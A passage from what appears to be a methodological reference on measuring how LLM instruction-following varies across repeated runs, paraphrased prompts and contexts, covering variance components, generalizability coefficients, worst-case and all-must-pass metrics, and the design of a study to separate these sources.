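| 0.80 and 0.80 | Pass, fail | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | Pass, fail | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | Pass, pass | 0.04 | 0 |

In the first case, which is the invented run-dependent model again, rewording the prompt only has the effect of changing the random seed. In the second, the wording has a slight effect, but greedy decoding makes one wording always pass and the other always fail. In the third, greedy decoding hides a large difference between wordings that users would notice at ordinary settings.

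The columns could therefore be similar for two reasons. Rephrasing a prompt may affect responses almost entirely as a new random seed would. Or greedy decoding may remove most of the random variation, and the real effects of wording may happen to be about as large as the random variation at temperature 1. The first explanation is simpler because it accounts for the match in all four models without a coincidence. Running each rephrasing several times at temperature 1 would distinguish the two explanations. If wording matters, responses to different wordings will disagree more often than responses to the same wording.

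### How the shares compare across studies

The range of shares is narrower than the debate between the studies suggests.

| What changed | Study | Share of variance within a prompt, instruction or question |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of IFEval, temperature 0.7 | Zhang and colleagues | 30–43% |
| Runs of IFEval, temperature 1 | Dong and colleagues | 28–45% |
| Runs of mathematics, coding and other tests | Wang | about 50% |
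| Rephrasings of IFEval, temperature 0 | Dong and colleagues | 29–43%, and 66% for GPT-5 |
| Twelve templates, human scoring | Hua and colleagues | 21–33% |
| Typos, padding, personas and paraphrases | Romanou and colleagues | about half for most open models, over 25% for commercial ones |

The first two rows support the beta-binomial estimates. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times, and their range is nearly the same as the one calculated from pass^10 for mostly different models.

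On the common scale, the results in the last two rows differ by a factor of about two at most, though their conclusions seem to conflict. Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of scoring, while Romanou and colleagues conclude that it causes up to half of the variance. Their methods could explain the difference. Hua and colleagues left the question intact and had people mark the answers, while Romanou and colleagues used harsher changes, some of which may also have caused scoring errors.

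The two benchmarks used in both studies are GPQA (difficult science questions) and ARC (school science questions), and GPQA is the more sensitive in both. On GPQA, the within-question share is 33% for Hua and colleagues' model and over half across Romanou and colleagues' models. On ARC, it is 23% and less than half, respectively.

Pooling datasets can also lower the within-question share of variance. Hua and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 for their six datasets together and at most 0.79 for any one alone, so the within-question share is 19% in the pooled data but at least 21% in each dataset. Combining easy and hard datasets adds variance between questions, so the same inconsistency is a smaller fraction of the total, even though the answers are no more consistent.

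Hua and colleagues' results can also be converted to an absolute variance if the 50 hand-marked questions represent the whole dataset. Gemma 2 9B averaged 90.3% on ARC-Challenge when scored by the judge model. With a kappa of 0.765, its within-question variance is about 0.021, so the verdict differs between two templates on about 4% of questions. This is close to GPT-5's rate for rephrased instructions, although within-question variance is 23% of the total for Gemma and 66% for GPT-5.

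It also explains why Gemma's average hardly moved. If those changes occurred independently on the dataset's 1,172 test questions, the template averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.42 percentage points, close to the observed 0.46. Independent changes would therefore account for nearly all the variation between templates, so the main effect of the template is close to zero even though individual answers change.

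### Context on the same scale

IFEval++ allows one rough comparison between wording and context. Applying the same subtraction to the prompts with an added distractor gives a within-instruction variance of 0.029 for GPT-5, 0.041 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.059 for Qwen3-8B and 0.052 for Gemma 3 27B. All four exceed the rephrasing figures, though GPT-5's does so only slightly. The assumption of equal difficulty is weaker here, because an extra constraint may make every prompt harder. Part of the excess may therefore come from context lowering compliance generally, rather than changing which instructions fail.

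Dong and colleagues also tried six system prompts on IFEval++. Some personas lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and a system prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions did not help. One persona significantly reduced Qwen3-8B's reliability but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. This is an interaction between model and context, σ²(mc), but its size cannot be estimated from reliable@10 alone.

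In Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, the interaction between model and agent harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, or a variance of 0.0012. The data cover 22,198 trials of 17 models with six harnesses.

The interaction variance is much smaller than the run variances above, but it doesn't shrink as tasks and runs are added, while the effect of run variance does. If the average within-task variance were 0.10, one run of the benchmark's 89 tasks would add 0.10/89, or about 0.0011, to the variance of a model's score. Averaging five runs would reduce that to about 0.0002. With one harness, the interaction adds 0.0012 regardless of the number of runs.

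The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only repeated trials of the same tasks, separate four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Messing's intervals also allow for the choice of tasks and harness, and all 16 pairs overlap. A developer choosing between two neighbouring models therefore has reason to test both in the harness they plan to use. For a user with a single task, variation between runs is still much the larger of the two components.

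### Probabilities and log-odds

All the figures so far are on the percentage scale, where a change from 50% to 54% compliance counts the same as a change from 95% to 99%. On the log-odds scale, the first change is 0.16 and the second is 1.65. The usual log-odds model also fixes the run-to-run variance at π²/3, or about 3.3, whereas on the percentage scale it shrinks as pass rates approach 100%.

Switching from probabilities to log-odds may change the variance shares a little or a lot. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, differences between questions in the same category account for 72.2% of the variance with probabilities and 71.4% with log-odds, though the small share from prompts more than doubles. For GPT-5's rephrasings, the fitted beta curve implies a within-instruction share of 66% on the probability scale and about 2% on the log-odds scale.

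The second figure is hard to believe as a description of GPT-5. Most of the log-odds variance comes from differences between instructions that fail, say, once in a thousand attempts and once in a million. Because 541 test cases are too few to measure those differences, they come from the assumed curve. The log-odds scale still matters, because a service that handles millions of requests has good reason to distinguish these two failure rates, and they look almost the same on the probability scale.

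Probabilities are better for predicting how often a verdict will change because they convert directly into rates of disagreement. Comparing shares between two studies is meaningful only if both used the same scale. If studies published the pass rate for each prompt, readers could calculate the shares on either scale.

### How uncertain the components are

Published intervals for variance components can be much too narrow. Haase and colleagues estimate that prompts explain 36.4% of the variance in originality, with a 95% interval from 35.8% to 37.1%. They calculated the interval by resampling the 100 runs within each combination of model and prompt, keeping the same 12 models and ten prompts. It therefore shows how much the estimate would change with new runs of those prompts, but not how much it would change with ten new prompts.

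For the second question, the number of prompts matters more than the number of responses. The chi-squared distribution gives the uncertainty in a facet's variance component if the facet's n levels are a random sample, their effects are roughly normal, and each effect is well measured.

| Levels of the facet | 95% interval for the true variance, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 39 |
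| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.3 |

With ten prompts and the other components held at their estimates, the share due to prompts could be anywhere from 21% to 66%. Haase and colleagues chose their prompts to represent different strategies, so this interval is only a guide. Even with 12,000 responses, the study can't establish whether prompts matter more than models for originality.

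The first row applies to many studies of judges and scaffolds because they compare only three or four. In Messing's safety analysis, the terms that involve judges account for 73% of the variance with all three judges and between 68% and 83% when any one is left out. This is good evidence that no single judge produced the result but weak evidence about other judges, and Messing treats the three as a fixed panel for the main estimates. Gringras's interval is very wide for a similar reason.

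Using few questions also makes estimates imprecise. In Hua and colleagues' hand-marked sample from GPQA, all twelve templates produced the same verdict on 26 of 50 questions. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 39% to 65%.

### Data that could support a better analysis

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 trials would allow a proper G-study of part of the problem, because they vary tasks, models, harnesses and runs. They average about 2.4 trials per combination of model, task and harness if every combination was run, and more if some were not. They can support separate estimates of σ²(r), σ²(mc) and the interactions with tasks, at least where a combination has two or more trials. They contain no paraphrases, and they measure whether an agent completed a task, which is broader than compliance with an instruction.

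Rabanser and colleagues' records complement these. They ran each original task five times and also generated five paraphrases of it. The repeated runs estimate σ²(r), and disagreement between paraphrases estimates σ²(r) + σ²(w:i), so subtracting the first from the second gives the effect of wording. GAIA, with 165 tasks, is the more useful source because their τ-bench sample has only 26. The accuracy ratio isn't enough to calculate the effect of wording, so this analysis needs the result of every attempt. The problem with greedy decoding would also affect the estimates for models that ran at temperature zero.

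Haase and colleagues' data include 100 runs of every prompt, so restricting the analysis to the baseline and the four minor variations would give a good estimate of how rewording compares with sampling on that one task. Romanou and colleagues' single runs don't allow this comparison.

The most useful release for instruction following is the IFEval++ benchmark. Dong and colleagues have published its prompts and scoring code, so other researchers can generate the missing repetitions. Running each original prompt and its three rephrasings five times would produce 10,820 responses per model.

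## Which paraphrases and contexts should count, and whether the worst case matters most

Repeated runs of IFEval++ would measure the effect of rewording only for the rephrasings that Dong and colleagues chose. Other researchers might choose different ones, or report each instruction's worst result instead of its average. More data can't resolve these differences, because the right choice depends on what the score is for.

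### What counts as the same instruction

"At most 600 words" and "at most 610 words" are different instructions, not paraphrases, because a 605-word response complies with only the second. If a study changes the limit, any difference in results belongs in σ²(i), the variance between instructions. Counting it in σ²(w:i), the variance between wordings of the same instruction, exaggerates the effect of wording. However, two limits this similar are hardly independent samples of what people ask for. A researcher interested in word limits generally can treat the limit as a separate facet, nested within that type of constraint.

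Published tests of whether a paraphrase preserves meaning vary in strictness. Romanou and colleagues mainly test whether the correct answer stays the same, which suits quiz questions but is too weak for instruction following. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of France? Reply in lowercase" have the same correct answer but different requirements. Dong and colleagues check each variant against its scoring code, which is closer to what is needed. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, then corrected them by hand so that each kept the meaning and read fluently. They required fluency, which excludes typos, because they expect flawed prompts to do worse and find only failures on well-formed prompts surprising. A company whose customers type on their phones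 might reasonably include typos in its tests.

### Exchangeable wordings

Preserving the meaning is not enough to make wording a random facet. The paraphrases must also be *exchangeable*: before seeing any results, the researcher should have no reason to expect one to do better than another. Formally, if ν₁, ..., ν_W are the effects of an instruction's W wordings, their joint distribution must stay the same when the labels are shuffled:

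P(ν₁, ν₂, ..., ν_W) = P(ν_π(1), ν_π(2), ..., ν_π(W)) for every reordering π

This is why Messing varies only word choice and sentence structure, and requires that no variant be systematically better than the others. The sensible reading of this requirement is that nobody could have predicted the differences in performance from the kind of wording. It can't mean that all variants perform equally well, because the wording component would then be zero by assumption.

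Zhan and colleagues' request to "avoid using any number of words other than N" sets the same requirement as "answer using exactly N words", but most people would expect models to follow it less often. Negative phrasing is better treated as a separate factor with its own average effect. Otherwise, the estimated variance due to wording depends on how many awkward negatives the researchers happened to write.

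Contexts are harder to treat as exchangeable than paraphrases. A one-line system prompt, a 5,000-token manual and a ten-turn conversation are different kinds of context, and anyone could guess before testing that some will disrupt instruction following more than others. To sample contexts at random, a researcher must first define a narrower population, such as the system prompts of customer-service products.

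Messing used simulations to test how much a violation matters. When the effects of some prompt variants had up to eight times the variance of others, projections of a study's precision were still within 2% of the correct value on average. This suggests that somewhat uneven variants do little harm, but it doesn't show what happens when every variant in the pool comes from the wrong population.

### Who writes the paraphrases

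Most studies have a model write the paraphrases, which can bias the results. For example, the variants may be too similar. Claude wrote Messing's variants by rephrasing a seed prompt, and Messing expects prompts from different researchers to vary more, so the estimated wording component is a lower bound. *Prompt Stability Scoring*, a set of slides about a method for text annotation, describes variants generated by a paraphrasing program called PEGASUS at several temperatures. Stability fell as PEGASUS's temperature rose, so the measured sensitivity depended partly on that setting.

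The second bias is that prompts written by a model may be easier to follow, as Romanou and colleagues suspected of those written by GPT-4o. Easier prompts raise the average score, whereas paraphrases that are too similar reduce the spread of scores. Adding more paraphrases from the same source doesn't correct either bias.

People who write benchmarks have habits of phrasing too. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, define a model's true performance on a question as its average over all natural phrasings. They write the score φ on a question with phrasing x as

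φ = θ + s(x) + ε

where θ is the true performance, s(x) is the effect of the phrasing and ε is random error. The phrasing effects average zero over all natural phrasings, but a benchmark's authors tend to write all their questions in a similar style, so the effects in the benchmark may not cancel. The scores alone can't reveal this. If θ were five points higher and every s(x) five points lower, the results would look identical, however many questions the authors added.

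To estimate this bias, Jo and Wilson compared scores on each benchmark's original wording with the average score over altered versions, using seven small open models and eight tasks. The scores differed systematically in 38 of the 56 model-task pairs, by up to 15 percentage points. The direction depended on the model. On a rhyming task, Llama 3.2 3B scored below its average with the original wording, while two other models scored above theirs, so this bias can change a ranking. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the largest difference was 8 points.

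Their remedy is open to the same objection, because averaging over generated versions replaces the benchmark authors' style with the generator's. If the generator has its own bias, the same algebra applies. Wordings collected from many real users would be a better check.

### When a facet is fixed

Suppose a company wants to choose between models and will deploy the winner with one particular system prompt. Context is then a fixed facet. Let E be the remaining relative error when a benchmark uses one context. The generalizability coefficient for ranking models is

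context random: σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mc) + E)

context fixed: (σ²(m) + σ²(mc)) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mc) + E)

The denominators are the same. Fixing the facet moves its interaction, here σ²(mc), out of the error and into the score being estimated, as with Sam Jones's three essay topics. If a model does unusually well with the company's system prompt, that is a good reason for the company to buy it, but a benchmark meant for all users should treat that advantage as error.

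With invented values of 0.0010 for σ²(m), 0.0010 for σ²(mc) and 0.0005 for E, the same responses give a coefficient of 0.80 for the company and 0.40 for the general benchmark. The company gains nothing by testing other system prompts, but testing five contexts reduces the interaction's contribution to the benchmark's error to 0.0002 and raises the benchmark's coefficient to at least 0.59.

Even when a company fixes its system prompt, customers' wording and the earlier turns of their conversations still vary, so those facets stay random. If the company rewrites the prompt every month, the model-by-prompt interaction becomes a source of error again.

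The same switch explains why the earlier worked example, with four runs per wording, has two different correlations. The test-retest correlation (0.76) is the coefficient for a developer who will always use those exact wordings, and the parallel-forms correlation (0.38) is for someone whose users will write their own.

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) measured how each language model ordered 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, by preference. The study used five prompt formats, including a forced choice between two outcomes and a question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another. With formats as a random facet, the coefficient was 0.348, and raising it to 0.80 would take about 38 formats. With the same five formats fixed, the coefficient would be about 0.84 (calculated for this reference from the published shares).

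The right figure is debatable. A forced choice and an exchange rate may measure different things, in which case the formats are not exchangeable and 0.348 mostly shows that they disagree. But saying that a model prefers one outcome to another, without naming a format, implies that the result would hold with other formats, and the low figure is the relevant one for that claim.

A facet can also be fixed by default. Hung planned to vary the deployment context but tested only one, and lists this as a limit on the conclusions. Most instruction-following benchmarks have the same limit, but their papers seldom mention it.

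### The case for averages

Average compliance over wordings is the success rate for a user whose wording is drawn at random from the same pool. Estimating it takes little compute, because a benchmark of 541 instructions with one random paraphrase each already averages over 541 wordings. At GPT-5's estimated within-instruction variance of 0.026, wording and run-to-run variation together add a standard error of only about 0.7 percentage points (calculated for this reference).

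An average needs a measure of spread beside it. For question *i* with m perturbed versions, Jo and Wilson propose the mean absolute distance:

M = (1/m) Σ |φ_j − φ̄|

where φ_j is the score on version *j* and φ̄ is the average over versions. For pass-or-fail scores, M equals 2φ̄(1 − φ̄), the chance that two versions drawn at random, with repeats allowed, give different verdicts (calculated for this reference). It ranged from about 10 to 50 points for the small open models and from 0 to 30 for the two GPT-4.1 models. Unlike a worst-case bound, it tells users how far a single result is likely to be from the average.

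An average failure rate can be adequate even when failures are expensive. If a service handles a million requests and each failure costs the same, its expected loss depends only on that average. The worst case matters more when failures don't occur at random. Someone trying to get round a rule in a system prompt can keep rewording the request until the model breaks the rule, and the average failure rate over ordinary wordings will then greatly understate the risk.

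### The case for the worst prompt

Cao and colleagues argue that users can't be expected to find the best wording, especially when they have a single request and no test data. They measured performance on each request's original wording and ten paraphrases of it. A judge model estimated the probability that each response was better than GPT-4 Turbo's. The "worst" column averages each request's lowest score across all requests, and the "best" column averages the highest.

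| Model | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.8% | 4.2% | 45.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 20.0% | 5.4% | 39.9% |

The choice of measure changes the order within both the top pair and the bottom pair, though the differences are small. Bad wordings were also hard to predict. Agreement between the seven models on which wordings were better was only 0.24, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement, so a developer can't find one model's bad wordings by testing them on another.

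The large gaps between the best and worst wordings add little information beyond the standard deviation across wordings. Each gap is mostly that standard deviation multiplied by a number that depends on how many wordings the researchers tried. For all seven models, the gap was between 2.7 and 2.9 times the standard deviation, and eleven random draws from a bell curve typically span about 3.2 standard deviations (both calculated for this reference).

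The lowest score among several wordings is partly due to chance, so it tends to understate how well the worst wording performs. Suppose ten wordings all have a compliance probability of 0.8 and each gets five runs. The lowest of the ten pass rates will average about 51%. With 50 runs each, it will average about 71%, still below the true 80% (both averages calculated for this reference). The highest score tends to be too high for the same reason. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed between evaluation conditions, especially on small budgets. It recommends ranking prompts by a lower confidence bound, which favours a prompt with solid evidence over one with a few lucky results.

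### How all-must-pass scores fall

Measures such as pass^k and reliable@k also depend on the number of attempts, although they don't involve finding the worst prompt. Their scores can only stay level or fall for the same model, because a success probability raised to the power k never rises as k grows.

The table shows the invented models alongside GPT-5, whose values come from the beta curve fitted to its rephrasings in the previous section. All values were calculated for this reference. Each prompt in a case uses a new wording.

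| Prompts that must all pass | Fixed-failure model | Run-dependent or wording-dependent model | GPT-5, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% | 85% |
| 100 | 80% | almost 0% | 71% |

The last row for GPT-5 extrapolates well beyond the data, but the score can only fall as prompts are added, approaching the share of instructions that the model never fails. No finite test can establish that share, because a failure rate as low as one in a million can look like zero. An all-must-pass score therefore means little without its k, and scores with different k are not comparable.

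The application should determine k. If an agent has to obey the same rule in ten successive steps, k = 10 matches the actual task, although the steps may not be independent. Few ordinary users send ten rewordings of one request and need all ten to work, so for them reliable@10 is better understood as a stress test that magnifies small differences between models.

### Estimating the whole distribution

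One compromise is to estimate how performance is distributed over many prompts and let readers choose the part of the distribution they need. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed PromptEval to do this in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. They suggest the median for typical performance, the 95% quantile for an expert prompt writer, and the 5% quantile for a user who knows nothing about prompting. With 100 prompt templates, the 5% quantile is the fifth-lowest average score. Unlike the minimum, the 5% quantile settles towards a fixed value as researchers add templates from the same source.

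Running every template on every question would be expensive, so PromptEval runs a small sample of the combinations, spread evenly over templates and questions. It then fits a model from educational testing. In the simplest version, template *t* succeeds on question *j* with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_t − β_j)))

where θ_t is the quality of the template and β_j is the difficulty of the question. The fitted model predicts the missing results, and each template's score combines these predictions with the observed results. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text. On MMLU, the method estimated the distribution over 100 templates for about the cost of running two templates in full. Extreme quantiles needed more data than the median.

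The quantiles describe the pool of templates, and Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose that pool. Their MMLU templates vary the formatting, as Sclar and colleagues do, so it is doubtful that the lowest 5% represent novices. A 5% quantile of accuracy averaged over all subjects would also miss most of the variation within subjects. The best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart on a single subject, but each template's gains and losses on different subjects largely cancelled, so overall accuracy varied little between templates.

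*N²* (2025) uses information from similar models and tasks, which PromptEval treats separately, and recovered the distributions when 30% of the entries were missing. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits one or more beta curves to the success rates. With 300 observed results on MMLU, its average error was 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for the version of PromptEval that uses no features of the text. The version that uses them was more accurate than the beta method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and on MMLU with larger budgets. The beta method also ignores differences in difficulty between questions, so a template that happens to be tested on easier questions can look better than it is.

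The same curves can predict pass^k when k is larger than the number of runs. With ten runs per task, their predictions of pass^60 were off by 4.9 points on average, compared with 12.0 points for raising each observed success rate to the 60th power. When there are at least k runs, Tironi and colleagues recommend estimating pass^k by counting directly.

PromptEval needs some adaptation for instruction following because it estimates a template's quality from that template's results on many questions. A paraphrase of "answer in JSON" belongs to one instruction, so only general features of style can be pooled across instructions. The beta method doesn't need shared templates. A researcher could treat each wording of each instruction as a separate case, run it at least twice, and estimate what share of cases have a compliance probability below, say, 0.9.

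## A study design that separates the three sources

In a study to settle how much inconsistency comes from runs, wording and context, the arrangement of the calls matters more than their number. A design with 100 instructions, three paraphrases of each, 30 contexts and two runs of every combination needs 18,000 responses per model, fewer than the 24,000 calls per model that Messing made for the MMLU analysis.

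### What to sample

The researcher starts by choosing the object of measurement. If the aim is to find the largest source of inconsistency, instructions are the natural choice, with a separate analysis for each model. If the aim is to rank models, the models become the objects, and the study needs many unrelated ones. Leaderboards contain fewer of these than they appear to. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard and points out that many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

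The instructions should come from a stated population, such as the constraints in real users' requests, and a simple program should be able to check whether a response follows them. Choosing instructions because a model followed them only some of the time in a pilot run would exaggerate the role of sampling, since run-to-run variance is greatest for those instructions.

Each instruction then needs three paraphrases, preferably by different writers, that the same scoring code can check. The researcher should finalize them before seeing any results. Otherwise it is too easy to drop a wording because it did badly.

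A reasonable plan is to use three kinds of context, with ten examples of each: system prompts from customer-service products, saved conversations on other subjects, and extra tasks in the same message. The kind of context is a fixed factor, and the example within each kind is a random factor. The conversations have to be saved transcripts because a simulated user's messages would vary between runs. Every context must be compatible with every instruction.

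The design uses 30 contexts alongside its 100 instructions because, with only three or four contexts, the estimated variance between them would be as imprecise as in the studies that compared a few judges or scaffolds.

The study should cross contexts with instructions, so that every wording of every instruction appears in all 30 contexts. If each instruction had its own context, a disruptive context would look the same as a difficult instruction. Crossing also shows whether a context lowers compliance with everything or only with certain instructions.

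### Running and scoring

Every combination of instruction, wording and context needs at least two runs, in separate sessions and with stored responses turned off. The temperature should match what users get, because at temperature zero a change of wording can have the same effect as a new random seed. The calls should go out in random order, because if all the calls for one context went out during a busy hour, any effect of the server would look like an effect of the context.

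The researcher should then score a random subset of responses twice, taking some from every context and wording. If a program did the first scoring, the second scorer can be a person or an independently written check. The researcher should mainly compare error rates between conditions, since only a difference in those rates can create a false effect of wording or context on average scores.

A judge model should also score the same responses again, because inconsistent scoring adds to the apparent variation between runs. Suppose that two runs of a prompt get different verdicts 20% of the time, and that the judge changes its verdict on 4% of responses when rescoring them. The variance is half the rate of disagreement in each case, so scoring noise accounts for 0.02 of the 0.10 run variance, and differences between responses account for the remaining 0.08.

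Finally, the researcher repeats the whole study a few weeks later, with an open-weight model on local hardware as a control. Two dates are enough to show whether compliance changed and for which instructions, but not to estimate how much it typically varies from month to month.

### Reading the components from disagreement rates

Four disagreement rates mostly separate the effects of sampling, paraphrase and context for one model on one date. The rates in the table are invented, and "share" means that the two responses have that condition in common.

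| Two responses to the same instruction | How often the verdicts differ | Half the rate equals |
|---|---|---|
| Share wording and context | 20% | σ²(r) |
| Share context only | 26% | σ²(r) + σ²(w:i) + σ²(cw:i) |
| Share wording only | 32% | σ²(r) + σ²(c) + σ²(ic) + σ²(cw:i) |
| Share neither | 36% | σ²(r) + σ²(w:i) + σ²(c) + σ²(ic) + σ²(cw:i) |

The run component is half of 20%, or 0.10. Subtracting the third row from the fourth leaves only the wording component, so σ²(w:i) is (0.36 − 0.32)/2 = 0.02. Subtracting the second row from the fourth leaves the two context terms, σ²(c) + σ²(ic), which total 0.05. The remaining 0.01 is σ²(cw:i), the part of the wording effect that depends on the context. In this example, sampling is the largest source, context is half as large, and wording is a fifth as large.

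The researcher separates the two context terms by comparing the average pass rates across contexts. The spread of these averages, corrected for chance differences, gives σ²(c), and the remaining context variance is σ²(ic).

A *mixed model*, which estimates all the components together, gives the same decomposition and handles missing responses. To show how these estimates would change with other instructions and contexts, a bootstrap has to resample whole instructions and whole contexts. Resampling only the runs, as in the study of creative prompts, shows much less uncertainty. According to Messing, when a facet has about three levels, the usual 95% intervals for an average score contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time. Simulating new data from the fitted model largely corrects this.

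A pilot can show whether the full study is worth running. Messing suggests that 30 items, two prompt variants and three runs (180 calls) are enough to identify the largest component, and recommends three variants and five runs for usable estimates. Messing also tested a larger pilot, using about 4,000 calls from a 54,000-call study of judges, and it ranked the components correctly. But when the judges used a rating scale, the pilot underestimated the error variance of the average score by about a quarter. The test was also lenient, because the pilot data came from the full study. A pilot for the design here would also need several contexts.

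### Projecting the precision of other designs

The invented components from the earlier worked example can serve for a D-study: 0.057 for instructions, 0.057 for paraphrases and 0.146 for runs. For one model in one context, with I instructions, W paraphrases of each and R runs of each paraphrase, the variance of the average pass rate is

Var(mean) = (σ²(i) + σ²(w:i)/W + σ²(r)/(WR)) / I

With 500 instructions and one call for each, the variance of the estimate is 0.260/500 = 0.00052, which gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

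| Instructions | Paraphrases of each | Runs of each paraphrase | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 1 | 4 | 2,000 | 1.7 points |
| 500 | 4 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

Four paraphrases with one run each give a standard error of 1.47 points, slightly lower than the 1.51 points that would remain even with unlimited runs of a single paraphrase. New instructions reduce the error further, because they average out all three components.

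In these figures, the 500 instructions count as a sample of what people ask for. If a company cares only about those 500, σ²(i) no longer counts as error, and the first three standard errors fall to 2.0, 1.4 and 1.0 points. Paraphrases then have a larger advantage over reruns.

### Effects that do not shrink as instructions are added

The formula above leaves out the effect that a context has on all instructions alike. This effect adds σ²(c)/C to the variance, where C is the number of contexts, and using more instructions doesn't reduce it. For example, if contexts affect all instructions equally and shift average compliance with a standard deviation of three percentage points, σ²(c) is 0.0009.

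| Design, with four paraphrases and one run of each | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 instructions, one context | 2,000 | 3.3 points |
| 5,000 instructions, one context | 20,000 | 3.0 points |
| 500 instructions, calls spread evenly over ten contexts | 2,000 | 1.7 points |

Making ten times as many calls barely reduces the error if they all use the same context. Spreading the original 2,000 calls over ten contexts nearly halves it, and the only extra work is writing the contexts.

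Ordinary confidence intervals hide this problem, as they did in the Chatbot Arena simulation. Messing also simulated an evaluation in which the prompt, the temperature and the judge each shifted all the scores. Nominal 95% intervals based on one configuration contained the average over all configurations 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000. Messing chose large shifts to make the effect visible, so the exact percentages don't apply to other benchmarks.

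Anand used 350,000 judgments of language models' answers and found the same kind of limit, a ceiling on the generalizability coefficient for benchmarks with a single judge. The number of questions needed to reach a target coefficient rises steeply as the target approaches this ceiling. The table shows the results for MT-Bench with its own scoring instructions, where the ceiling for one judge was 0.798.

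| Target coefficient | Judges needed with 30 questions | Questions needed with one judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 77 |
| 0.78 | 3 | 209 |
| 0.80 | 3 | no number is enough |

The ceiling depends on the scoring method. With a general-purpose rubric in place of MT-Bench's own instructions, the ceiling on the same questions fell to 0.623, and reaching a coefficient of 0.80 required 18 judges. When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the ceiling was 0.986, so one judge was enough. That estimate rests on only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its interval, 0.934, is above the ceilings for MT-Bench. However, a system won these comparisons 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Adding questions doesn't remove this bias either, but showing each pair in both orders does.

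If a benchmark's users agree that its score represents one particular judge's verdict, the judge becomes a fixed facet, like a company's permanent system prompt, and the ceiling no longer applies.

### When to rerun and when to reword

The preference for paraphrases over reruns doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Suppose a researcher can make n calls per instruction, so WR = n. The run term, σ²(r)/(WR), equals σ²(r)/n however the calls are divided between paraphrases and reruns. Only σ²(w:i)/W changes, and it is smallest when every call uses a new paraphrase. If all calls cost the same, using new paraphrases therefore gives a more precise estimate of the average than reruns do, unless wording has no effect, in which case the two are equally precise.

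With one run per paraphrase, the researcher can still calculate a valid standard error for the average by comparing the instructions' pass rates. But separating wording from sampling requires reruns. For 500 instructions with eight calls each, the usual approximation gives these standard errors for the estimate of σ²(w:i):

| Calls per instruction | If σ²(w:i) is 0.057 | If σ²(w:i) is 0.010 |
|---|---|---|
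| 8 paraphrases, 1 run each | cannot be estimated | cannot be estimated |
| 4 paraphrases, 2 runs each | 0.0053 | 0.0038 |
| 2 paraphrases, 4 runs each | 0.0060 | 0.0031 |

Two runs are enough when wording matters a good deal, but more help when its effect is small compared with that of sampling. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for judge models. When the total number of calls is fixed, one part of the noise between calls stays the same however the calls are divided, while a second, "quadratic" part shrinks with more repeats. The quadratic part arises when a calculation multiplies noisy scores together, as estimating a variance does.

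Paraphrases also have a cost of their own, because somebody has to write and check them. If a paraphrase costs *a* and a call costs *b*, each paraphrase with R runs costs a + bR. The best R makes the product of this cost and the noise per paraphrase as small as possible:

(σ²(w:i) + σ²(r)/R) × (a + bR)

Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives

R = √( (a/b) × σ²(r)/σ²(w:i) )

If checking a paraphrase costs as much as ten calls, the invented variance components give √(10 × 2.56), or about five runs per paraphrase. On the same budget, five runs per paraphrase leave 42% less variance from wording and sampling than one run. If the formula gives less than one, one run per paraphrase is best.

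A researcher who tests ten models writes each paraphrase once but calls all ten models every time it is run. Writing a paraphrase then costs the same as one run, instead of ten times as much, and the best number of runs per paraphrase falls to one or two. Large comparisons should therefore use more paraphrases and fewer reruns than tests of a single model.

These rules give every instruction the same number of calls. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes spending more on questions whose scores vary more between versions. With B calls in total, question i gets

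m(i) = B × s(i) / (sum of s over all questions)

calls, where s(i) is the standard deviation of that question's scores. Since nobody knows s(i) in advance, the method estimates it from a few initial calls to every question and then distributes the rest. This works poorly for pass-or-fail scores if the first stage is too small. A prompt with a 90% compliance probability gives three identical verdicts 73% of the time, and the method would then assume that it never varies and give it no more calls. A minimum number of later calls for every prompt would prevent this.

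Repeated runs can be informative even when they all agree. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs, and use disagreements between the runs to put an upper limit on the error. If the runs vary little, the method gives a narrower interval at the same confidence level.

### Reconciling the advice of Wang and Messing

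Wang recommends averaging over repeated runs, while Messing found that reruns on MMLU mostly waste money. The allocation rule explains why both can be right.

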